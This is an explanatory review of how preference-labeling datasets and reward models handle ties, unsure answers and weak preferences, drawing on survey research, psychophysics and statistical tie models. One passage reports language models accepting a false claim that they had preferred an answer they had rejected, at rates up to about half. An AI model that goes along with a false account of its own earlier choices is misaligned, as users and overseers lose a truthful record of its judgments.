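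One plausible reason for the difference is that the students answered online, with no interviewer to impress. The midpoints were also labelled differently, with the words "neither" and "nor" on the British scale and only a face symbol or no label on the Austrian one. Pew's Australian respondents, nearly all of whom answered online, also moved from the middle to "Not sure".

Removing the midpoint does not solve the problem either, because some people really are neutral. On Wetzelhütter's questions about support from the student union, 80% of students who took a side were satisfied when the scale had a midpoint, compared with 69% when it did not. Midpoints made up about a third of answers across the survey, so the drop is roughly what we would see if students who wanted the midpoint split evenly between the two sides.

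A tie option in a preference task is also a midpoint, so some labelers who could not follow either answer may choose it instead of saying they don't know. Sturgis and colleagues recommend a follow-up question to separate "don't know" from neutral answers, although they acknowledge this adds time and cost.

### What is a forced guess worth?

The case for forcing a choice is strongest when people know more than they think. Psychophysicists test this with two-alternative forced choice. An observer watches two brief intervals, one of which contains a faint spot of light, and has to say which. The experimenter knows the correct answer and can check whether the observer's guesses beat chance.

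Signal detection theory explains how they could. Each interval produces an internal impression whose strength varies randomly. The impression from the interval with the spot is stronger on average by an amount called d′ ("d-prime"), measured in standard deviations of a single impression. An observer who always picks the stronger impression is right with probability

P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The √2 appears because the observer compares two noisy impressions. When d′ is 1, the level that Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, use to define a threshold, the observer is right 76% of the time.

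Now suppose the observer may say "unsure" and does so whenever the two impressions differ by less than a personal cutoff. The table shows the theory's predictions for two observers who see equally well, both with a d′ of 1.

| | Cutoff of 1 | Cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials marked "unsure" | 42% | 74% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts given | 86% | 93% |
| Accuracy on "unsure" trials if forced to pick the stronger impression | 62% | 70% |
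| Accuracy if forced on every trial | 76% | 76% |

The observer with the higher cutoff says "unsure" far more often and looks more accurate when giving a verdict, but differs only in being more cautious. When observers are free to answer "unsure", their results therefore reflect both sensitivity and caution, a problem that forced choice avoids. The table also shows how much information the unsure trials can contain.

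Experiments suggest that uncertain answers have some value. In the 1880s, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow found that people comparing slightly different pressures on a finger beat chance even when they reported no confidence in their answers. In *Are you sure?*, five observers chose the interval that contained a spot and said whether they were "absolutely certain". When the spot was just bright enough for them to detect half the time, they were certain about roughly half of those detections. This implies that about two thirds of the answers given without certainty were right, including lucky guesses on missed spots. But some of those observers may have been fairly confident, so this is weaker evidence than Peirce and Jastrow's.

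García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana dispute the assumption that an unsure observer still picks the stronger impression. They point out that the standard theory of same-different judgments assumes observers treat slightly different stimuli as equal. The theory drops that assumption for forced choice, even though experimenters often tell observers to guess when the stimuli seem equal. If undecided observers pick at random, accuracy on the unsure trials is 50%, and the overall accuracy of the first observer in the table is 71% instead of 76%.

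They then simulated 2,000 sets of responses under each of several formats. With the same number of trials, allowing an "undecided" response gave more accurate estimates of the observers' sensitivity than forced choice did. However, they assumed that undecided observers have no useful leaning, so the simulation shows how much accuracy forced choice loses if that assumption is true, but doesn't test the assumption.

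Researchers have also tested formats that avoid the dilemma. *Are you sure?* describes earlier work suggesting that a choice with an added "uncertain" option can be about as efficient as a yes-or-no question, and less biased. Other researchers have proposed four buttons, one for each combination of verdict and high or low confidence, which may remove the bias entirely. The experiment on certainty used this layout, and its simulations predicted that the extra information would cut the number of trials needed by 30% to 40%.

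The four-button format also lets a designer settle the dispute for a particular task by checking low-confidence verdicts on cases with known answers. If about half are right, the designer can treat such verdicts as abstentions, but if 60% are right, they are worth keeping.

### Annotators who did not notice a swap

Choice-blindness experiments cast doubt on how firmly people hold even the preferences they have just reported. The experimenter secretly replaces a person's choice with the option they rejected, then asks them to explain why they chose it. In one version with photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

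Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to preference labeling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of those choices, the next page labeled the rejected answer as their selection and asked them to justify choosing it. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

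Poor memory or inattention could explain many of the missed swaps, because the swaps came after the choice, when participants could no longer see the two answers side by side. The result therefore does not mean that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the participant's explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they retained some of their original judgment. Only 21% of explanations drew on the substituted answer, and another 35.5% were too vague to match to either. The study is better evidence that asking people to explain their choices will not reliably expose the weak ones.

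Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Models sometimes needed their earlier explanation to detect the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when it had explained its choice, but 51.7% of the time when it had given only a verdict.

Wu tested how unreliable labels affect reward models by randomly reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels in about 160,000 human preference pairs. The average score gap between the preferred and rejected answers in a test set halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Guesses are wrong about half the time, so labelers would produce these error rates by guessing on about a third and two thirds of the pairs.

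The Bradley-Terry model should learn some of this shrinkage. If 90% of people prefer answer A and 16% of labels flip at random, 77% of labels will favor A. The fitted score gap then falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still ranks first. This helps explain why the small model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong.

The wrong labels affected which answers the reward models picked, not just the scale of their scores. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best, and graded the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. Yet even the reward model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates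 grew, so the failure was not visible in its own scores.

Wu also found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Wu argues that this matters because choice blindness is most likely on close pairs. But the experiment overstates the harm from forced guessing, because a labeler who guesses on close pairs will get about half of them right. It better models a bias that consistently favors the worse answer on such pairs. The evidence linking choice blindness to close pairs comes from the language models. Wu classed a model's preference as "weak" when it disagreed with the human label, but such disagreement is an imperfect sign that the pair was close.

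### What applies to paid labelers

Fatigue and low effort probably matter at least as much for labelers as for survey respondents, since labelers may judge hundreds of similar items. Krosnick and colleagues' findings suggest that a labeler will choose "can't tell" more often late in a session, even if the pairs are no harder. A designer can check for this by randomizing the order of the pairs. *Cascading Biases* (2022) uses time spent and length of text to look for satisficing among crowdworkers who write reading-comprehension questions. These measures are imperfect because a worker may think for a long time and then write a short question. Labelers are also paid differently from most survey respondents, which can make guessing more attractive than honestly skipping an item.

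The design of the form also affects how people label. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators who judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. The results differed significantly when the same task was split across two screens. Adding a "can't tell" button may therefore also change the answers of people who don't press it.

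Differences in caution should also carry over to labeling. If each pair goes to only one labeler, nobody can tell whether an "unsure" reflects a close pair or a cautious person. If all labelers judge some of the same pairs, researchers can estimate each labeler's cutoff for answering "unsure."

Survey findings about people with little information are most relevant to labelers who judge material outside their expertise. A labeler who cannot read code is much like a respondent who knows nothing about the estate tax. But most labelers have an advantage over survey respondents because they can see both answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than stating an abstract preference, and that labelers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect non-attitudes mainly in judgments about things like harm, political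 neutrality and emotional support.

The psychophysics carries over least well to judgments such as which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. Guesses about a spot of light, or about which of two answers contains a factual error, can be scored as right or wrong. Judgments of kindness have no correct answer to check against, so "better than chance" has no clear meaning. A designer can only ask whether the leaning is stable, whether other people share it, and what it depends on.

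Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a labeler who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts. If the choice varies because different legitimate considerations come to mind, the labeler has a weak preference for A, which a model can reasonably learn. If it varies with the order of the answers or the wording of the question, forcing more choices will teach the model about answer order and question wording. Good evidence supports using a forced choice with a confidence rating for factual comparisons. The evidence for forcing a choice is much thinner for contested values, where labelers need a way to say that they have no preference.

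## What have preference datasets let labelers say, and what became of the unclear answers?

Developers of preference datasets decide which answers labelers may give and which of those answers to use in training. They have often let labelers express doubt, then deleted the doubtful answers or trained on them like any other preference.

### From "can't tell" to forced choice

In an early experiment, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) let labelers distinguish between a tie and a comparison they couldn't judge. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They could choose either clip, "tie" if the clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, the researchers told them to expect many ties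 where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen.

If a contractor preferred one clip, that clip got all the weight in the label. A tie gave each clip half, which is a soft label (a training target between 0 and 1). The researchers left "can't tell" pairs out of the data. This makes sense because a tie is evidence that two clips deserve similar scores, while "can't tell" is mainly evidence about the contractor. But the researchers discouraged both answers. They supplied tiebreakers for several robots, such as the height of the robot's center, and asked people judging Atari clips to use "can't tell" only if they were truly confused.

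According to Anthropic's own description, quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the company excluded ties and preferences of the weakest available strength from the preference data it used in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant. It gave all remaining comparisons equal weight.

Meta required labelers to choose but let them say they were unsure. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), labelers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The last grade covers both answers that differ little and labelers who can't decide. Meta kept these pairs in training. For stronger preferences, it added a margin to the loss that pushed the reward model's scores for the two answers further apart. For the "unsure" grade the margin was zero, which left the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so training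 treated an unsure choice as an ordinary preference.

Those choices were hard to predict. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with 80.7% of the "significantly better" labels in its own test set, but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better/unsure" ones, where guessing would give 50%. The labelers may have been close to guessing too, or they may have noticed details that the model missed. A chart in *Llama 2*, which doesn't state the percentages, shows that the share of unsure and negligible preferences also rose sharply over 14 weekly batches. It rose because the models improved and labelers more often faced two good answers.

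For its next models, Meta called the weakest grade "marginally better" and no longer mentioned being unsure. It trained both the reward model and the DPO stage only on pairs in the top two grades and discarded the rest (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Labelers had to choose, and Meta then abstained for them when their preference was weak, using the stated strength of preference as the measure of confidence. Meta also removed the margin, so the two remaining grades counted equally. According to Lambert, the margin's benefit had shrunk with scale.

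Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that this wastes labels that took people time to produce and loses the information in the grades. Meta gave labelers another way to deal with two similar answers. They could edit the one they preferred, which added a third version ranked above both.

### Neutral steps and bad answers

OpenAI's PRM800K dataset contains judgments on individual steps in math solutions. The researchers asked labelers to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as right or wrong (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*).

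Counting neutral steps as correct or incorrect made little difference. The researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, scoring each solution by the product of the model's probabilities that each step was correct. The chosen solution was right for 78.2% of problems when neutral steps counted as correct, and 77.4% when they counted as incorrect. Scoring by the lowest step probability instead gave 77.6% and 77.8%.

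The meaning of a neutral label is less clear. In the main text, Lightman and colleagues say it indicates ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading. In their summary of the labeling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress toward the solution. A labeler who followed those instructions would probably mark a misleading step negative. A correct step that was hard to check would also be negative, so the labels don't separate steps that labelers couldn't verify from steps that were wrong. The later instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) make this explicit. Steps that take extensive effort to verify are "BAD", and the middle grade, "OK", includes correct steps that add little. This rule may suit a developer who wants models to write solutions people can check, but it hides how often labelers couldn't tell whether a step was correct.

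OpenAI's labelers could also fail to finish a task. Of 1,085,590 step labels, the researchers kept about 800,000 after removing those from unfinished tasks and those collected for quality control. The published total combines the two removed groups, so at most about a quarter of the labels came from unfinished tasks.

On Chatbot Arena, the person who judges the answers also wrote the question. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that users who can't choose a winner may continue the conversation until they can. Those who are still unsure can press "tie" or "both are bad". Both buttons describe the answers rather than the user's uncertainty, so someone who asked about tax law and can't tell which of two confident replies is right must misreport the problem or leave without voting.

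### Current datasets

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. They choose one answer or a tie, and say whether a preferred answer is significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2's annotators rate each answer separately from 1 to 5, so a tie is two equal ratings rather than a separate option. NVIDIA left about 2,000 of 12,000 pairs out of the original release because annotators disagreed too much on them.

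NVIDIA's newer dataset, HelpSteer3, also gives labelers no tie option, yet the published data contain ties. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA keeps the three scores that agree most, removes the pair if those three differ by more than 2, and rounds their average to a whole number. If two people find the second answer slightly better (1) and one finds the first slightly better (−1), the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie.

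If the difference is measured between the highest and lowest scores, every tie in the dataset is a two-to-one split of this kind. Any other split, such as −2 and 1, differs by at least 3, so NVIDIA removes it. NVIDIA publishes the ties but does not train reward models on them, so the training data contain no pair on which the three retained labelers preferred different answers. People whose scores NVIDIA dropped may still have disagreed with them. For instance, scores of −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2 become a slight preference for the second answer.

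A single report that neither answer is valid also removes the pair.

The number of weak preferences may depend partly on who manages the labelers. Scores cluster around −2 and 2 in the general, science and code data, which one vendor handled, but around zero in the multilingual data, which another vendor handled. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that the first vendor may have trained its labelers to give stronger judgments, and also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike.

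In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal memories the participant had supplied, and the other did not. Participants used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Of 821 usable judgments, 148 (18%) were ties.

| Data | Options for an unclear case | What developers did with the answers | Published frequency |
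|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari clips, 2017 | Tie; can't tell | Trained on ties as half-and-half labels; dropped "can't tell" | Not given |
| Anthropic dialogues, 2022 | Weakest preference | Dropped them | Not given |
| Llama 2 | Negligibly better/unsure | Trained on them as wins | Rising, but no percentages |
| Llama 3 | Slightly better; marginally better | Dropped them | Not given |
| PRM800K | Neutral | Kept them; counted them as correct when scoring solutions | Not given |
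| Chatbot Arena | Tie; both are bad | Recorded them as votes | Median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models |
| MultiPref | Tie; slightly better | Released each annotator's answer | Annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | Equal or nearly equal ratings | Left high-disagreement pairs out of the first release | Annotators disagreed on 24% of pairs |
| HelpSteer3 | Slightly better; neither is valid | Published averaged ties but did not train on them; removed pairs with an invalid report | Not given |
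| ChatGPT memory study, 2026 | About the same; slightly better | Tested models only on "much better" | 18% ties |

### When one button means three things

Suppose labelers compare two models' answers to 100 coding questions and report no preference on 30. Perhaps both models solved all 30, or both failed, or the labelers couldn't read the code. The developer should record a tie in the first case, get better answers in the second, and find labelers who can program in the third. If labelers have only one "no preference" button for all three cases, the developer can't tell which applies without having the pairs judged again.

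Two bad answers are a particular problem because a half-and-half label trains the reward model to give them similar scores without indicating whether those scores should be high or low. In the pendulum task, the model could learn that falling is bad from comparisons in which an upright pendulum beat a fallen one. When labelers see only two answers to a prompt and both are bad, there may be no comparison with a better answer.

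Meta's safety data suggest that pairs with two bad answers could be common. Labelers chose between two answers and also recorded whether each was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred answer was safe in 18%. Labelers had to pick a winner in every pair, so without the safety label nobody would have known that about a third of the winners were unsafe. Unlike a "both bad" button, a separate question about absolute quality still lets labelers report which bad answer is worse.

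Of the reasons a labeler might have for not choosing, ignorance is the one that most often lacks its own button. One 2026 protocol described earlier has a separate tie label but still combines "both bad" with "cannot judge". The 2017 robot experiment had a separate "can't tell" button but recorded two failures as a tie.

### Why annotators disagree

A case can also be unclear because annotators confidently choose different answers. Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of these disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then independently classified 50 new pairs from each. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

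| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals (four categories) | Up to 20% each | Up to 4% each |

One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what the server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request.

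The percentages are approximate because the samples were small and the three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also left out pairs on which annotators reported only ties or slight preferences, so the 39% and 24% disagreement rates exclude the mildest cases. At the other extreme, annotators significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

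A tie button would do little to reveal those strong disagreements, because each annotator has a definite preference to report. The disagreements become visible only if several people judge the same pair and the developer keeps each person's answer. Developers usually train on the majority's choice, which gives a three-to-one split the same label as a unanimous vote.

### Do weak preferences last?

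The memory study also included a rare check on whether people repeat their choices. Three days after the first session, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

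Strong preferences were more stable, as expected, but with so few repeats the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. The true rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. A participant who moved to "about the same" counted as not repeating the choice, so some of the changes were not full reversals. But the researchers had chosen pairs whose answers differed substantially, and preferences on more similar pairs may be even less stable.

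A repeat rate of 58.6% sounds close to useless, but it understates how informative a single slight preference may be. Suppose a person has a usual favorite in each pair and picks it with probability p every time, independently and with no ties. The two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 58.6% when p is about 0.71, and 73.9% when p is about 0.85. On these assumptions, a slight preference identifies the person's usual favorite about 71% of the time. Many such labels together would be informative, but the sample is small, so p could be much closer to 0.5.

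The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" judgments because slight preferences were less consistent. That left 291 of the 821 judgments (35%). The model predicted the participant's choice in 72.8% of these, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge that had seen no examples.

### Publishing only the clear cases

It is reasonable to test models on clear cases. If people often reverse a choice within three days, a model that disagrees with the first choice hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *Llama 2* also argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. But an accuracy figure from clear cases has low coverage. The 72.8% result is little evidence of how the model performs on the other 65% of judgments, where it might express a strong preference that the user doesn't share.

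Ties can be informative. When the memory study compared answers written under its ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their memories in 38.7% of cases, preferred the one that didn't in 41.9%, and saw no real difference in 19.4%. Because the researchers included ties in this comparison, readers can see that personalization often made no difference to users, which the 291 clear cases alone would not have shown.

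Filtering also makes annotators appear to agree more. Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 when they included the disputed pairs. HelpSteer3's published figure is 0.89. NVIDIA attributes this partly to careful recruitment and quality control, and its labelers compared the answers directly instead of rating each one. But NVIDIA also removed the scores that agreed least and the pairs with large disagreements, which would raise the figure even if the labelers were no better.

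The loss probably grows as models improve. If pairs of good answers become more common, as Meta found, a rule that keeps only strong preferences will discard more of each new batch. In more of the remaining pairs, one model will have made an obvious mistake, so the data will contain less evidence about how to choose between two competent answers.

Developers can train on a filtered dataset and still publish the rest. OpenAI released all of the roughly 1.09 million labels in PRM800K and did its filtering afterward. Zhang and colleagues could study disputed pairs in HelpSteer2 only because its creators helped them obtain and release the individual annotations, including those left out of the first release. Users of HelpSteer3 can train on its averaged ties, which NVIDIA chose to skip, but not on the pairs that NVIDIA removed because one labeler thought both answers were invalid.

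## How can a reward model learn from a tie or an unclear label?

Developers have often discarded ties and weak preferences, partly because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't represent them. To train on these labels, a developer has to decide what each one implies about the gap between two answers' scores. Some choices make the learned gaps too large or too small.

### Dropping, forcing and splitting

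Let d be the gap rA − rB, and σ(d) the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeler prefers A. The label z is 1 if the labeler chose A and 0 if the labeler chose B. The standard loss for one pair is

−z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

Training pushes the gap d in proportion to z − σ(d), the label minus the model's predicted chance that A wins. If the gap is 1, that chance is 0.73, so a verdict for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27, and a verdict for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.73.

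Dropping a tied pair gives the model no training signal from it. The gap between the two answers' scores then depends on what the model learns from other pairs, and it can be large. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that DPO models trained only on clear pairs often strongly favored one answer in a near-tied pair.

A developer can instead make labelers pick a winner. If they settle ties by coin flip, half of the pushes in this example are +0.27 and half are −0.73, for an average of −0.23. A soft label of 0.5 gives −0.23 every time. Both methods therefore pull the gap toward zero equally on average, but coin flips add noise. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Chatbot Arena's researchers treated ties as the soft label does when they ranked models, counting each one as halfway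 between a win and a loss.

### Two models of a tie

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability. Chen and colleagues describe two such extensions, based on different assumptions about why judges report ties.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) started from the limits of perception. Suppose a judge perceives the true gap plus some random noise with a logistic distribution. A judge who always chooses the answer that seems better follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α. The judge chooses A if the perceived gap is above α, chooses B if it is below −α, and reports a tie if it falls between them. This gives

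P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The model's parameter is usually written as ν = e^α, where α is the threshold. Two equal answers tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so they tie half the time when ν = 3 (α ≈ 1.10). When ν = 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Roger Davidson (1970) started from a rule about choices, Luce's choice axiom. In this setting, it requires the odds of A winning rather than B to equal e^d, the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, however common ties are. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

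P(tie) = 2ν · √(P(A wins) · P(B wins))

By the choice axiom, P(B wins) is e^(−d) times P(A wins), so P(tie) is 2ν · e^(−d/2) times P(A wins). The three probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2))

Two equally good answers tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so they tie half the time when ν = 1. Some statisticians use δ = 2ν instead, as in *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022), so ν = 1 corresponds to δ = 2. In *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019), Firth, Kosmidis and Turner note that the right value differs between applications because it describes how common ties are.

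With a parameter of 1, Davidson's formula gives the same probabilities as a judge who compares the answers twice and reports a tie if the two comparisons disagree. Each comparison follows the Bradley-Terry model with half the true gap.

### One pair under each treatment

Suppose the true gap is 1 and very many judges compare the pair. Under the Rao-Kupper model with a parameter of 3, A gets 47.5% of the verdicts, ties get 41.5% and B gets 10.9%. Under Davidson's model with a parameter of 1, the shares are 38.7%, 47.0% and 14.3%. The table shows the gap a developer would estimate from these verdicts.

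| Treatment of ties | Estimated gap if Rao-Kupper is true | Estimated gap if Davidson is true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them and fit Bradley-Terry | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Use labels of 0.5 and fit Bradley-Terry | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Force a choice, and judges flip a coin | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Force a choice, and judges follow their leanings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fit the true model of ties | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whether dropping ties biases the reward therefore depends on how the ties arise. Under the Rao-Kupper model, judges give a verdict only when they perceive a large gap, and few perceive a large gap in favor of B. The odds of A over B among their verdicts are 4.4 to 1, while the true gap implies 2.7 to 1. Under Davidson's model, the odds among verdicts are 2.7 to 1 no matter how many judges report a tie.

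Davidson's model can be split into two steps, first whether the verdict is decisive and then who wins if it is. Dropping ties discards only the information from the first step. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use a similar two-step model of LLM judges who list how two items differ. They also learn from the first step, because a judge who doesn't mention a feature probably saw little difference in it. Ties carry the same kind of information about the size of a gap. In the Davidson example, a developer who drops ties needs about 13% more comparisons for an equally precise estimate, and more than twice as many if the true gap is 3.

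A developer can check whether the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model fits better by comparing labelers who often report ties with equally skilled labelers who rarely do. On the same pairs, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that verdicts from the labelers who report more ties will be more one-sided, while Davidson's model predicts no difference. Signal detection theory makes the same prediction as Rao-Kupper, since cautious observers are more accurate when they do give a verdict. Dropping ties therefore probably exaggerates the gaps between responses when labelers are simply hesitant about small differences.

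Half labels make the estimated gap too small under both models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives the size of this error for the Rao-Kupper model, assuming that labelers who have to choose between tied answers pick at random. With a parameter of 3, the estimate is too small by about a quarter when the true gap is close to zero, and by at most 0.51 when it is large. Each true gap gives a different estimate, so the formula can be used to recover the true gap from the estimate. For example, an estimate of 0.77 corresponds to a true gap of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu apply this correction to reward models trained on existing forced-choice data.

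The correction depends on the assumption that judges who would report a tie choose at random when forced to pick. In the Rao-Kupper model, these judges still perceive some gap, which favors A 62% of the time in the example. If they followed that leaning when forced to choose, the Bradley-Terry estimate would already be correct at 1.00, and the correction would wrongly raise it to 1.29.

Forced choices that follow real leanings are thus better than half labels, which are too conservative, and better than coin flips, which add noise as well. In the Rao-Kupper example, a developer needs about 1.9 times as many coin-flip labels as half labels to estimate the average label with the same precision. But forced choice isn't always better than a tie option with a proper model. If the developer knows the threshold, one three-way verdict in this example gives as much information about the gap as 1.4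 forced choices that follow real leanings. Under Davidson's model, one such forced choice gives as much information as about 1.7 three-way verdicts.

### When the size of the gap matters

All the estimates in the table rank A above B. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, Davidson's model ranks items in the same order as a system that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. A developer who only wants to know which model is better may therefore lose little by splitting ties.

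Training depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. Both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO use a parameter β to limit how far the language model moves from its starting point. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(d/β), where d is the gap. If β is 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies those odds by 7.4. Estimating the gap as 1.47 would multiply them by 19, and estimating it as 0.50 would multiply them by 2.7.

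Tuning β can offset an error that affects all gaps equally, but labelers may report ties more often on some kinds of prompt. Suppose they never report ties on math questions but have a Rao-Kupper threshold of 1.10 on requests for poems. If the developer drops the ties, a true gap of 1 gives an estimate of 1.00 for math and 1.47 for poems. Training would change the language model's poems more than the labelers' preferences justify, and no single value of β would be right for both math and poems.

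### How a tie enters DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so the gap comes from the language model itself. Let π(A) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and π₀(A) the probability from the frozen copy. The gap is

d = β · log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β · log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

Chen and colleagues put this gap into the two tie models. The loss for each verdict is the negative logarithm of its probability:

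| Verdict | Rao-Kupper loss | Davidson loss |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | −log σ(d − α) | log(1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2)) |
| Tie | −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) + constant | log(1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2)) + d/2 + constant |

Both tie losses are lowest when d is zero. Their derivatives show how strongly each verdict pushes the gap. The next table gives these values for a pair whose current gap is 1, with a parameter of 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson.

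| Verdict | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +0.27 | +0.52 | +0.38 |
| Tie | −0.23 (with a label of 0.5) | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| B wins | −0.73 | −0.89 | −0.62 |

In all three columns, a tie pulls the gap toward zero and has no effect once the gap is zero. The pull is strongest in the Rao-Kupper model. But neither tie model shrinks the gap overall, because both also push harder than Bradley-Terry when A wins. If the verdicts arrive in the proportions the model predicts for a true gap of 1, the pushes and pulls cancel exactly when the gap is 1.

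A gap of zero means that the odds between the two answers are the same as in the frozen copy, which may not be even. If the copy was four times as likely to write A as B, a tie pulls the trained model back toward four to one. Ties in DPO therefore discourage unwarranted changes in the model's behavior, but they don't correct a bias it already had.

Chen and colleagues chose parameters of 3 and 1, assuming that labelers call equally good answers a tie half the time. Real labelers may have a very different tie rate, especially if their instructions discourage ties. If they called equally good answers a tie only 20% of the time, the right parameters would be 1.5 and 0.25. A developer can estimate the parameters from the data, but a single parameter for all labelers still can't account for some declaring ties more readily than others.

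### The case for half labels

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues defend soft labels without modeling how ties arise. Their target is the share of the population that would prefer A, and they assume that labels match this share on average. If 80% of people prefer A, the labels, each 0, 0.5 or 1, must average 0.8.

The standard loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, any scale that satisfies the assumption leads to the same reward model. A finer scale helps when data is limited, because its labels vary less. The table below shows this for a true preference of 0.8.

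| Labels allowed | How they can average 0.8 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% choose 1, 20% choose 0 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% choose 1, 40% choose 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% choose 1, 80% choose 0.75 | 0.01 |

The last two rows are best cases. If 70% choose A, 20% report a tie and 10% choose B, the average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.11.

A developer could turn fine labels into binary ones by adding noise. Each label of 0.5 would be replaced with a coin flip, and each 0.75 with a flip that lands on A three times in four. The average stays the same, so the binary labels contain the same signal with extra randomness. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem compared with binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models could fit pure noise in a dataset of a given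 size. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new pairs, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular reward model will be better.

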